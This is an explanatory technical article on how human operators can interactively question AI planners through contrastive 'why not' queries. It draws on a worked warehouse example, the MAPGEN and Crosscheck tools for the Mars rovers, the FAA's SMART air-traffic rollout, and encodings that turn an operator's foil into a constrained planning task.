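# Interactive questioning of AI planners by human operators: how to build it, what it costs to compute, and where it stops scaling

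## What it means to question a planner

An AI planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a set of goals, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goals. Engineers have used planners for Mars rovers, underwater vehicles, power networks and oil-well drilling. When mistakes would have serious consequences, a person usually has to authorise the plan before it is carried out, and that person may not understand why it contains the actions it does. In interactive questioning, the person names something they would have expected instead, and the system works out what would follow from it. The person then accepts the plan, changes it or asks another question.

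### A small planning task

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) uses a warehouse example small enough to work through by hand. Six shelves, sh1 to sh6, stand in a ring. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, start at sh5 and sh3. Pallet p1 has to get from sh3 to sh6, and pallet p2 from sh6 to sh1. A robot can drive to a neighbouring shelf, load a pallet, unload it, or prepare a shelf to receive one. Two robots can't occupy the same shelf, a pallet can only go onto a prepared shelf, and a robot holding a pallet can't prepare a shelf.

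A *state* is the list of facts that hold at one moment, for example that Tom is at sh5, p2 is at sh6 and sh1 is free. Anything missing from the list counts as false. An *action* has *conditions*, which must hold for the action to be possible, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. To drive from sh5 to sh6, Tom must be at sh5, sh6 must be free and a route must join the two. Afterwards Tom is at sh6 and sh5 is free. Because driving takes time, sh6 counts as taken as soon as Tom sets off and sh5 stays taken until Tom arrives, so a moving robot blocks two shelves. A *goal* is a fact that must hold at the end. The warehouse has two goals, one per pallet.

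A *planning task* consists of a starting state, a set of actions, goals and a measure of cost. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action's conditions hold when it is taken and the goals hold at the end. Its *cost* is whatever the operator wants to keep low, such as money, fuel or time. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) writes a plan as $\pi = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$. The plan takes the initial state $I$ to the goal $G$ at cost $c(\pi) = \sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the cost of action $a_i$, and the optimal plan $\pi^*$ has the lowest total cost. When robots work in parallel, the usual measure is the *makespan*, the time from the start of the first action to the end of the last, which is no longer simply the sum of the actions' durations.

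Researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, the standard since the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which lists the types of object, the types of fact and a template for each action, and a problem, which lists the particular robots and pallets, the starting facts, the goals and the cost measure. Filling in the warehouse's four templates gives 84 concrete actions, counting only drives between neighbouring shelves.

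This formal description of facts and actions is the planner's *model*. Drew McDermott, who led the design of PDDL, wanted models to contain "axioms, not advice", a maxim that Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) recall in *Explainable Planning*. The modeller describes what can happen and leaves the planner to work out what to do. This makes questioning practical, because someone can add a requirement to the model and run the same planner again without changing its code.

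### Any plan or the best plan

An optimal planner guarantees that its plan has the lowest possible cost, while a satisficing planner guarantees only that its plan works. A satisficing planner may search extensively for a low-cost plan, and may even find an optimal one, but it doesn't prove that the plan is optimal.

The difference hardly matters for the warehouse. But proving a plan optimal means ruling out every better plan, and even this small example allows about 119,000 arrangements (30 ways to place the robots, times 62 for the pallets, times 64 for which shelves are ready). Each added robot or pallet multiplies that number.

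Planning competitions have measured how much computation that proof takes. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011), which covers the test problems of the 2004 competition, reports that satisficing planners usually ran several orders of magnitude faster than optimal ones. Their plans can still be close to optimal. In one domain, the speed-tuned version of LPG-td, a satisficing planner, found plans at most 10% longer than the optimum. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), an overview of the same event, connects the speed gap to theory, since in most benchmark domains finding some plan is computationally easy but finding the best one is hard.

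The gap between optimal planners and satisficing planners, which don't guarantee an optimal plan, hasn't closed. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, describe a domain about fitting circuits onto quantum hardware. No optimal planner solved more than 14 of its track's tasks in that domain, with half an hour for each, while the best satisficing planner solved at least 20 in its own track, with plans close to the reference cost. The competition's 2026 numeric tracks still separate the two kinds. Satisficing planners also keep getting better. Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, reran 29 of them on the same modern machines and tasks. The best entrant from 2000 solved 537 tasks, the best from 2008 solved 644, and the best from 2023 solved 953.

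In a large task, the plan on the operator's screen has very likely not been shown to be the best, so an operator who thinks another plan would be quicker may be right.

### Why question a plan that works

The warehouse plan is optimal, at about 20 time units, but it still looks wrong. Tom drives to sh6, prepares it and leaves for sh1 without taking p2, which is at sh6 and has to go to sh1. Jerry carries both pallets.

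An operator might object to a plan because they know something that is missing from the model. In this plan, Jerry unloads p1 at sh6 before picking up p2, so the shelf briefly holds both pallets. The model allows this, but if the real shelf only has room for one, the plan can't be carried out. The operator may also be the one missing information. A newcomer who doesn't know that a loaded robot can't prepare a shelf will think Tom has wasted a trip.

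An operator and a planner can also have the same facts but evaluate plans differently. In the warehouse, the planner minimizes time, while the operator may also care about wear on Jerry or about keeping Tom near the loading bay. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that plans often disappoint people for this reason.

A plan can also baffle an operator when nobody is mistaken, because the planner can search further than the operator can. Fox and colleagues give an example from an electricity network, where a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. By the evening peak, demand would be too high to leave the network any room to reconfigure, so the planner had to make the change while the load was still light.

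Krarup and colleagues express this as an inequality. $\Pi^H$ and $\Pi^P$ are the human's and the planner's models, including their goals and cost measures, and $\mathbb{C}^H$ and $\mathbb{C}^P$ represent what each can work out from a model. The human and the planner disagree whenever $\mathbb{C}^H(\Pi^H) \neq \mathbb{C}^P(\Pi^P)$, including when one of them finds no plan.

People then usually ask *contrastive questions*, which have the form "why A rather than B?". A is something in the plan, and B is the *foil*, the alternative the questioner has in mind. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 151 were contrastive questions about particular choices in the plan. The group was small, but the majority is large enough to take seriously.

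People often leave the foil unstated, and an answer can then address the wrong one. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed at all. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that foils also differ in how specific they are. The foil of "Why doesn't Tom carry anything?" is every plan in which Tom carries a pallet, while the foil of a bare "why this plan?" is every other plan. A system can't compute much until it knows which foil the operator means.

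### The loop

The exchange between operator and planner runs in a cycle. With the puzzle about Tom it goes like this:

1. The planner produces a plan.
2. The operator asks about it in ordinary words. There's a pallet at sh6 when Tom leaves, so why doesn't Tom pick it up?
3. The question becomes a formal query: why does Tom drive from sh6 to sh1 in this state, rather than load p2? In the prototype that Cashmore and colleagues built, the operator selects the formal question directly.
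4. The system computes. For this query it adds the foil to the planning task as a requirement, which gives a *constrained task*, and runs the planner again.
5. The system checks the resulting *alternative plan* against the original model and shows the two plans together, so that the operator can compare their costs.
6. The operator settles on a plan, or revises the request and goes round again.

Every plan for the constrained task should also be a plan for the original one. Cashmore and colleagues still insist on the check in step 5 because the operator may have verified the original model and has no reason to trust an altered copy.

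The warehouse example also shows why step 6 is needed. The first alternative plan has Tom lift p2 and put it straight back down, which satisfies the request literally but tells the operator very little. The operator needs a second round to specify what they meant. Over several rounds, the constrained tasks form a tree rooted at the original task, and the operator can go back to any branch and add a different requirement. Krarup and colleagues call this *plan negotiation*. It can end without agreement, since the operator may conclude that their own plan is better and use that.

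Questioning a planner requires the operator and the model to share a vocabulary, at least the names of the objects, facts and actions. If the model does not represent battery wear, a question about Jerry's battery cannot get past step 3.

The loop can also focus on goals instead of single actions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines each round by the goals under consideration, the subset that the next plan must reach, and one sample plan that reaches it. The operator then asks questions to help decide which goals to insist on in the next round.

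### Where the loop came from

The oldest source of the idea of questioning a planner is *mixed-initiative planning*, in which people and programs build a plan together. The chapter *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* gives the usual argument for it, that in many situations people won't accept a black box or a fully automated solution. A well-known example is MAPGEN, which was used to plan daily activities for NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers. Staff placed activities on timelines, and MAPGEN filled in the details, enforced the constraints and flagged any that an edit had broken.

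David Smith of NASA's Ames Research Center thought that this came too late. *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012) starts with the meeting that the rover scientists held every Martian night during the first year of operations. The geologists, atmospheric scientists and engineers there wanted more measurements than the rover had time, energy or storage for. They had no clear idea at first of what was achievable or what they preferred, and worked out both by looking at options. Smith therefore wanted scientists to use the planner from the start, reacting to draft plans ("keep these activities, but do A before 4pm") and asking questions about them.

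Smith also saw that some questions are harder to answer than others. A system can answer "Why is activity A in the plan?" by tracing which later actions depend on A. Answering "Why didn't you satisfy preference P?" seems to require running the planner again with P enforced and comparing the two plans, which is the core of the loop above.

In 2017, Fox and colleagues turned the idea into a research programme called explainable planning. They listed six questions that a planner's users should be able to ask: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, why its choice is better, why something can't be done, and, once the plan is running, why it does or doesn't need replanning. They also warned against answers that are true but uninformative, such as "because it got me closer to the goal". Sarwar (2026) extends the programme in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applying the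 same cycle of changing the model and planning again to systems that mix discrete switches with continuous motion.

An example in the 2017 paper shows how much a second plan can explain. Two rovers have to deliver a rock sample's data, a soil sample's data and an image. The planner has Rover0 sample the rock, and the whole job takes 53 time units. To show why it didn't use Rover1 for the rock, Fox and colleagues took that action away from Rover0 and replanned. In the new plan, Rover1 does everything and the job takes 63 units. That answers the question but leaves the operator wondering why Rover0 sits idle. When they required Rover0 to take part, the planner added a pointless drive. They found the explanation only in the problem's specification. Rover0 can't reach the soil, and only Rover1 carries a camera that works for the image, so the rock is the one job Rover0 can do.

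An operator can therefore get different kinds of answer. *Another plan* shows the result of following their foil and the cost of that plan. *A conflict between goals* shows which of their goals can't all be achieved together, as in Fouilhé and colleagues' example of parents who want to cook dinner and take the children to a match on the same evening. *A reason* identifies the fact that forces the outcome, such as Rover0's lack of a route to the soil.

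## What operators need from the dialogue

Before building a query system, a designer has to find out who will ask the questions, when, how much time they will have and what they can still change in the plan. A scientist who wants one more photograph, an engineer who must sign the plan and a manager who receives it an hour later might all ask "why not?" about the same activity, but each would need a different answer.

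### The Mars Exploration Rovers

The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, and each needed a new plan every Martian day. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues) puts the time available on the ground at 19.5 hours. Staff had only part of that time to build the plan, because they also had to analyse the previous day's data, collect the scientists' requests, add the engineers' needs, get the plan approved and turn it into commands.

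The Tactical Activity Planner was the person who built the plan with MAPGEN and presented it at an approval meeting. Scientists and mission specialists criticised the plan there, usually asking for small changes at most. The planner had to understand the plan, defend it and sign it off. The planner always had something to defend because the mission encouraged scientists to ask for more than could fit, so that no capacity went to waste.

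MAPGEN could build a whole plan with one command and fit in nearly as many observations as possible. The planners rarely used that function, because they found the structure of such plans hard to explain at the meeting and the plans often did not reflect preferences that nobody had managed to write into the model. They preferred to select a few observations, have MAPGEN fit them into the existing plan, look at the result and repeat. They ended up with similar plans, but they had followed each step and had a complete plan to show at almost any moment.

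Planners using MAPGEN couldn't find out why an activity wouldn't fit, or why it wouldn't move past a certain time. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations "the clearest lesson" of the deployment. MAPGEN offered one kind of explanation, a *nogood*, which is a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold together, meaning that removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. Planners found nogoods useful while editing constraints. But even a minimal set can be large, and during plan construction a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints. Only the developers looked at those, to debug the software.

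The nogoods grew so long partly because of choices the planner had made. A rover mustn't move its arm while driving, for example, so MAPGEN had to put one activity before the other, often arbitrarily. A new activity could then conflict with a long chain of these choices, most of which meant nothing to the person asking. To shorten the nogoods, Bresina and colleagues tried combining the small steps inside an activity into a single item and merging runs of durations and daily constraints that the planner already had. Together, these changes typically cut a nogood to a tenth of its length. The worst cases still had dozens of items, so the researchers also suggested letting users expand a summary piece by piece.

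A shorter diagnosis wouldn't have been enough, because the team also wanted MAPGEN to answer questions about trade-offs:

- What has to come out of the plan to give the arm more time, or to let the rover drive further?
- If a panorama doesn't fit as a whole, which parts of it do?
- What would have to be dropped or shortened to make room for another image?

Users had other requests that a list of questions would miss. They wanted to freeze part of a plan while the planner changed the rest, and to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule. They also wanted to express preferences. For example, a scientist could require three atmospheric images to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but couldn't ask for them to be as far apart as possible.

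A system should report how its search ended, because the operator's next step depends on it. To return control quickly, MAPGEN limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority, and rejected the activity once the search exceeded that limit. An observation could therefore be missing because it was impossible to fit, in which case the operator has to change a constraint, or because the search reached its limit, in which case a longer search might be enough.

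### Perseverance and Crosscheck

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina, 2007) recounts how experience with MAPGEN influenced the design of the ground system for the next rover mission. Automated scheduling nevertheless remained an exception on NASA's rovers until Perseverance. A few months before that rover landed in February 2021, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) described its scheduler and Crosscheck, a companion tool that explains why an activity is missing from the schedule.

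A scheduler receives a list of activities and mainly decides when each should happen. Perseverance's scheduler places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one it has placed. Revising earlier choices would take too long on the rover, where the scheduler gets so small a share of the processor that it runs several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop. Even without revisions, the team conservatively estimated that one run would take 60 seconds. Copilot, the version used on the ground, follows the same procedure so that staff can learn how the rover will behave.

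The science planners regard every activity they enter as mandatory, so whenever one is missing they want to know why. Crosscheck finds the reason in two stages.

Crosscheck first finds the earliest point at which the missing activity stops fitting. It reruns the scheduler with only the higher-priority half of the activities that came before the missing one, and checks whether the missing one now fits. If it fits, the point is in the other half; otherwise, it is in the half just tested. Crosscheck keeps halving the range this way, so with 100 earlier activities it needs about seven reruns.

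Crosscheck then looks for the constraints that clash at that point. It works out the periods in which the activity would satisfy each of seven types of constraint, such as the allowed start times or the need for the robotic arm. Suppose an activity has to start between 10:00 and 12:00 but depends on another that ends at 13:00. Each constraint can be satisfied on its own, but the two periods don't overlap, so Crosscheck reports that pair. If every pair overlaps, it checks every group of three, and so on. With $n$ constraints, there are $2^n$ groups to check in the worst case. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a smallest clashing group of more than three constraints.

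If the activity passes this test, it may still fail because of energy, peak power, heating or the rover's sleep. Often no single activity causes an energy shortage, so Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, largest first. In one example, warming up the drive system had used about 836,000 joules and warming the arm about 583,000, while the third item had used only about 69,000. A planner who needs energy for something else can see which activities to examine first. But the list can mislead because it includes activities from before the battery was last full, which no longer affect the shortage.

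Three constraints are much easier to read than MAPGEN's hundreds, but Crosscheck also handles a narrower problem. It compares one activity with a schedule whose earlier entries are already fixed, while a MAPGEN nogood traced a conflict through a plan in which many times were still flexible. Perseverance's scheduler never changes a placement, so it can fail to place an activity even when another schedule would fit everything. Crosscheck explains why this scheduler failed, which is what the science planners need if the rover will use the same procedure.

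Agrawal and colleagues also considered which constraints users could realistically change. Users can't change the fact that an activity needs the arm, but they can often widen its start window or move the activity it depends on. Crosscheck users had to work out a suitable change themselves, and the team listed explicit suggestions as future work.

The intended users tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions during development. They could usually tell what to change from its notes alone. Some had trouble with terms such as "valid interval", and they needed to know that the scheduler works in priority order to understand everything on the screen. This evidence is encouraging but informal, because the developers reported it themselves, without counts or a comparison with users who lacked the tool.

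### Air traffic in the United States

On Mars missions, the person who has to defend the plan uses the planning software directly, but in US air traffic a recommendation can pass through several people before it reaches the one who decides. On September 21, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington. The FAA had selected the company Air Space Intelligence for the project that June. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, traffic and controller staffing, to predict where there will be too many flights and recommend changes. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that staff can consider these changes hours or days ahead. Before the launch, officials spoke of eventually predicting conditions up to six months ahead, according to Flying's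 *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*.

According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), specialists at the SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

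Those managers can accept or decline a recommendation. The FAA hasn't made public whether they or the controllers can question it or ask for a different version. The agency's one-page fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, presents SMART as a planning layer that updates its forecasts and recommendations through the day. It says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and it doesn't mention questions or alternatives.

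In October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the project. Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* highlighted their question about whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after the facility's leaders have accepted it. The lawmakers also asked how the FAA records and evaluates such decisions. They wrote in their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) that, according to several sources, some frontline staff had learned of the rollout only days ahead or not at all. The FAA responded that it was continuing to test SMART and train employees.

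On November 10 the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 of its en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports. It reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights around Washington, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These averages cover only rerouted flights and don't show how many recommendations managers declined, or whether a manager with more information would have chosen differently. Two weeks later, House Democrats were still asking for details about testing, training and oversight, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

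This chain means that questions and reasons must pass between people, which is hardly necessary when one person builds and defends the plan. Suppose a manager wants to know what would happen if a flight left fifteen minutes later. The question has to reach someone who can run it, and the answer has to come back before the flight leaves. If the manager receives the recommendation without its reasons and the alternatives considered, they have little basis for refusing it.

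### Workload and reliance

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested whether more information about a plan helps operators catch its mistakes or only adds to their reading. Each participant acted as an operator directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions. The display showed the basic plans in one block, added the agent's reasoning in another, and added both its reasoning and its predictions, with their uncertainty, in a third.

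The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block because it didn't account for outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better when they saw more of the agent's reasoning and predictions, with no increase in workload or response time. Their situation was similar to that of an operator who knows something missing from the planner's model. But they could only choose between two plans the agent had prepared, and couldn't ask it for a third.

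The wider evidence mostly supports this. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments. When people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it, transparency tended to improve their performance and their situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display integrated the extra information, so a designer can't assume that showing more reasons will help.

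Operators can also over-rely on a planner, by accepting a wrong recommendation, or under-rely on it, by rejecting a right one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. This suggests giving operators answers they can check quickly, such as two plans side by side with the differences marked. A fluent paragraph defending the plan may not reduce over-reliance much if checking it takes as much work as planning again.

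*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested 199 people, comparing ordinary explanations with designs that pushed people to think for themselves first, for example by making them wait before they saw the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a dialogue helps people spot bad plans.

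Letting operators change a recommendation may reduce under-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Adjusting a plan is riskier than adjusting a forecast because one small edit can break a later action, so the system has to check every change.

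### How long people will wait

The best-known figures on waiting come from ordinary software. According to *Usability Engineering* (Nielsen, 1993), a response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds users want to turn to something else. *A Study on Tolerable Waiting Time* (Nah, 2004) put the tolerable wait for information on the web at about 2 seconds and found that people waited longer if the screen showed that something was happening.

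These numbers don't carry over directly to planning. An engineer who might save a day's observations will surely wait longer than someone loading a web page, though how much longer is uncertain. The 10-second figure is still a useful threshold for changing the design. If an answer will take longer than that, the system should let the operator keep working, show its progress, and record which version of the plan the question refers to, since the plan may change before the answer arrives.

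When the operator is planning for the next day, the upper limit comes from the meeting or deadline at which the plan becomes final. Let $T$ be the time left until then, $R$ the time needed to check and approve the final choice, and $n$ the number of questions the operator expects to ask one after another. Each question then has, on average,

$$d = \frac{T - R}{n}$$

for asking, computing and reading together. With 40 minutes left, 10 of them reserved for approval, and ten questions to ask, each round gets three minutes. A planner that takes five minutes per answer would allow at most six rounds, even if nobody spent any time reading. The operator could ask several questions at once, but often won't know what to ask second until the first answer arrives.

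During execution, the situation changes while the system computes. If Tom the warehouse robot is driving to a shelf when the operator asks for a different route, an alternative that starts from Tom's old position is useless by the time it appears. The system has to plan from the state it expects at the moment the operator could put the answer into effect. That moment must also come before the last time $t_{\text{last}}$ at which the alternative can still begin:

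$$t_{\text{ask}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{approve}} \le t_{\text{last}}.$$

Sometimes operators can't take part while the planner is making decisions. Activities on the previous rover mission finished on average 28% sooner than predicted, and Perseverance's onboard scheduler lets the rover use the time saved without waiting for staff on Earth. Operators then have to ask their questions beforehand, by simulating how the rover might react, or afterwards, by reconstructing what it did. Agrawal and colleagues intended the ground tools for both purposes.

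### A requirements list

The table is a starting point for a specification. Its deadlines are design judgements based on the limits above, and a team should replace them with times from its own operation.

| Question | Who asks, and when | Deadline | If no answer arrives in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | Anyone reviewing the plan | 1–2 seconds | Show which goals and later actions directly depend on it |
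| Why doesn't this activity fit, or why can't it move? | The person building the plan | 10 seconds | Report that the search stopped early, and never label the activity impossible |
| What would happen if we did B instead? | The person building or defending the plan, before approval | The average time per question, $d$, less time for asking and reading | Keep the original plan and show the best checked alternative so far |
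| What must we give up to add this? | Scientists and planners, before or during the approval meeting | A few minutes, or overnight for requests known in advance | Show any workable sacrifice, with a warning that a smaller one may exist |
| What has changed since the last version, and why? | Anyone who receives regular updates | With the update itself | List the changes and mark the reasons as missing |
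| Should we switch plans now? | The person in charge during execution | Early enough to check, approve and start the alternative | Continue the approved plan if it is still safe, otherwise follow a fallback agreed beforehand |

The specification also has to state who may act on an alternative. Many people should be allowed to ask questions, because a question doesn't change the real plan. The system should keep each alternative separate from that plan until it has checked the alternative against the original model and someone with authority has approved it. The approver needs to see the reasons and the costs, even if someone else asked the question.

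The specification should state who can withdraw an accepted plan and until when, and whether frontline staff can refuse to carry it out. It should also require a record of each question, the answer, the version of the plan and the final decision, even when the operator ran out of time.

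## Turning a "why not" question into a new planning problem

To answer "What would happen if we did B instead?", a system needs a plan that contains B. Krarup and colleagues use the loop described earlier to add B, the foil, to the planning task, rather than rewriting the planner to accept extra demands.

Let $\Pi$ be the original task and $\phi$ the foil, expressed as a test that any plan passes or fails. Every plan for the constrained task, written $\Pi \times \phi$, must be a plan for $\Pi$ that passes the test. Papers on this method call the constrained task the HModel and the alternative plan the HPlan, with H short for "hypothetical".

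The constrained task contains modified copies of some actions, and sometimes extra bookkeeping steps. Once the planner has finished, the system gives the copies their original names and deletes the bookkeeping steps. A separate program, VAL, then checks the plan against the original model. In the side-by-side display, unchanged actions are blue, actions that have moved in time are green, actions found only in the original plan are red, and new actions are yellow.

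Because the system treats the planner as a black box, it can show what follows from a different choice, but not how the planner searched or why it overlooked something.

### Seven kinds of question

Krarup and colleagues took their question types from 168 questions asked by 15 people with no background in planning, whom they recruited online. The participants watched three animated plans. In one, a family crossed a river under rules about who could sail the boat. In another, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. Participants wrote down each question and the moment that prompted it, and rewatched each animation until they had nothing more to ask.

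The researchers then split every question into what had happened and what the person had expected, called the foil. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Here the foil is a particular action, so the question is about replacing one action with another. If the participant had asked only why the son swapped, the foil would have been any plan without the swap.

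The table lists the seven types, with an example of each from the warehouse. The original warehouse plan takes 20.003 time units. The extra 0.003 is there because the planner, POPF, leaves a gap of 0.001 between actions that depend on each other.

| Question | Times asked | What the constrained task requires | Warehouse example and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 | A never happens | Tom never drives from sh1 to sh2: 23.502 |
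| Why A in this state, rather than B? | 35 | B happens at that point | Tom loads p2 instead of preparing sh6: no plan |
| Why isn't A in the plan? | 17 | A happens at least once | Tom loads p2 at sh6: 23.502 |
| Why does A come before B, rather than after (or the reverse)? | 10 | The opposite order | Jerry unloads p2 before p1: 27.503 |
| Why does A happen outside this time window? | 6 | A happens inside the window or not at all | Jerry unloads p2 only between 11 and 13: 23.502 |
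| Why does A happen now, rather than at least this much earlier or later? | 6 | A happens, and only in the shifted period | Tom prepares sh1 at least 8 units later: 27.501 |
| Why doesn't A happen in this time window? | 2 | A happens in the window, and may also happen at other times | Jerry unloads p2 between 11 and 13: no plan |

The other 17 questions were "what" or "how" questions, or were not about the plan, such as one about a square changing colour in the animation. For two of the three animations, participants were told to ask only about decisions in the plan, which must have raised the share of questions that fit the list. But the first animation had no such restriction, and 65 of the 67 questions about it were still "why" questions.

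The low counts for timing are a less reliable guide. Only 14 questions concerned when an action happened, but the participants were watching small puzzles and had no deadline. The staff who used MAPGEN for the Mars rovers wanted to know why an activity wouldn't move past a certain time. A team building a system for such work can expect many more timing questions.

### Adding or removing an action

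Suppose the operator asks why Tom doesn't load p2 at sh6. The system adds a new type of fact to the model, which records that a robot has loaded a certain pallet at a certain shelf. It changes the loading action so that every load leaves such a record, and then adds one particular record to the goals:

$$G' = G \cup \{\textit{done-load}(\text{Tom}, \text{p2}, \text{sh6})\}$$

The planner can now reach the goals only with a plan in which Tom loads p2 at sh6.

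The alternative plan takes 23.502 time units, about 3.5 more than the original, and it shows why Tom drove away from p2. A robot holding a pallet can't prepare a shelf, so Tom has to drive to sh1 and prepare it before coming back for p2. Meanwhile, Jerry waits at sh5 with p1 for 11 time units, until sh6 is free. In the original plan, Jerry drops p1 at sh6 and picks up p2 there, so no robot has to make a return trip.

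To remove an action, the system uses a fact that starts out true, such as "Tom has not yet driven from sh1 to sh2". It adds this fact to the goals and makes the action delete it. Nothing can make the fact true again, so any plan containing that drive fails. Deleting the driving action from the model would rule out every drive by every robot, because they all share one template.

The operator might ask about this drive because Tom has already prepared both shelves and seems to have no reason to go to sh2. Without the drive, the planner produces the same 23.502-unit plan as before. Tom was going to sh2 to let Jerry reach sh1, and if Tom can't get out of the way, Tom has to deliver p2. A third question, about when Jerry unloads p2, also leads to this plan. An interface could help the operator by pointing out such repeats, because they show that several questions are about the same choice of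 whether Jerry carries both pallets or each robot carries one.

### Replacing an action at a given moment

An operator might instead ask why Tom prepares sh6 rather than loading p2, which is right there. This foil applies to a particular moment. The system keeps the original plan up to that moment, carries out the operator's action and works out the state that results. It then gives the planner a new task that starts from that state and has the original goals. If the original plan is $\langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ and the operator wants $b$ instead of $a_i$, the alternative plan is

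$$\langle a_1, \dots, a_{i-1},\; b,\; a'_1, \dots, a'_m \rangle,$$

and the planner chooses only the actions after $b$.

Other actions may still be running when the new task begins. For example, Jerry is driving to sh4 while Tom loads p2. The new task starts when Tom finishes loading at 5.001, but Jerry doesn't arrive until 7.000, so the task has to include his arrival 1.999 time units after the start. (The paper's example gives 3 instead of 1.999, which doesn't match its own formula.) If the operator's action disrupts an action that is still running, VAL detects this when it checks the finished plan.

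In this case no plan exists. Both robots are holding pallets and no shelf is ready, so neither robot can prepare a shelf or put its pallet down.

The result depends heavily on the moment the operator picks. In the earlier prototype by Cashmore and colleagues, the operator asks for the same loading action one step later, just after Tom has prepared sh6. One shelf can now take a pallet, so a plan exists. In that plan, Tom lifts p2, puts it straight back on sh6 and carries on. The plan takes 23.504 units.

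An operator could easily misread "no plan exists" as "Tom can't deliver p2", which is false, since Tom delivers it in the 23.502-unit plan. The message should therefore specify that no plan exists if Tom loads p2 at this point and everything earlier stays the same. Fixing the earlier actions can also make a workable alternative look worse than it is, because the planner chose them to prepare for a different continuation. If the exact moment doesn't matter, the operator can require B and forbid A with the encodings for adding and removing actions. The planner can then rearrange the whole plan, but can't use A anywhere in it.

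### Changing the order or the timing

Jerry delivers p1 to sh6 and then p2 to sh1. To ask why it isn't the other way round, the operator requests that Jerry unload p2 first. The system replaces both unloading actions with new versions. The new version for p1 has an extra condition that becomes true only when Jerry has unloaded p2. With more than two actions, the system represents the requested order as a graph, with an arrow from each action to those that must follow it, and adds a condition for every arrow.

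The result is a 27.503-unit plan in which Jerry delivers p2 and Tom delivers p1. Jerry never unloads p1, so the plan doesn't show what the operator wanted to see. To see it, the operator also has to require that Jerry perform both actions.

The encoding also rules out the 23.502-unit plan, which the operator might have preferred. In that plan, Tom delivers p2 and then Jerry delivers p1, so the pallets arrive in the requested order, four units sooner than in the plan the system offers. But Jerry unloads p1 without having unloaded p2, which the extra condition forbids. Checking against the original model doesn't reveal this problem, because the check only catches invalid plans, and an encoding that forbids too much still produces valid ones. The system would do better to find out whether the operator cares about the order of the pallets or about what Jerry does before it runs the planner.

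The system enforces a time window by adding a fact to the model that is true only during that window. To restrict Jerry's unloading of p2 to the period from 11 to 13, it forbids the ordinary version of the action and adds a version that requires this fact. The planner avoids the restriction by giving the job to Tom, which again produces the 23.502-unit plan.

If the operator insists that Jerry unload p2 at sh1 in that window, the system combines the permission with a "has been done" fact in the goals. No plan can meet this demand, because Jerry needs at least 12 units to drive from sh3 to sh1 by the shorter route and 2 more to load a pallet, so it can't start unloading before 14. The planner only reports that it has no plan, and someone has to work out why separately.

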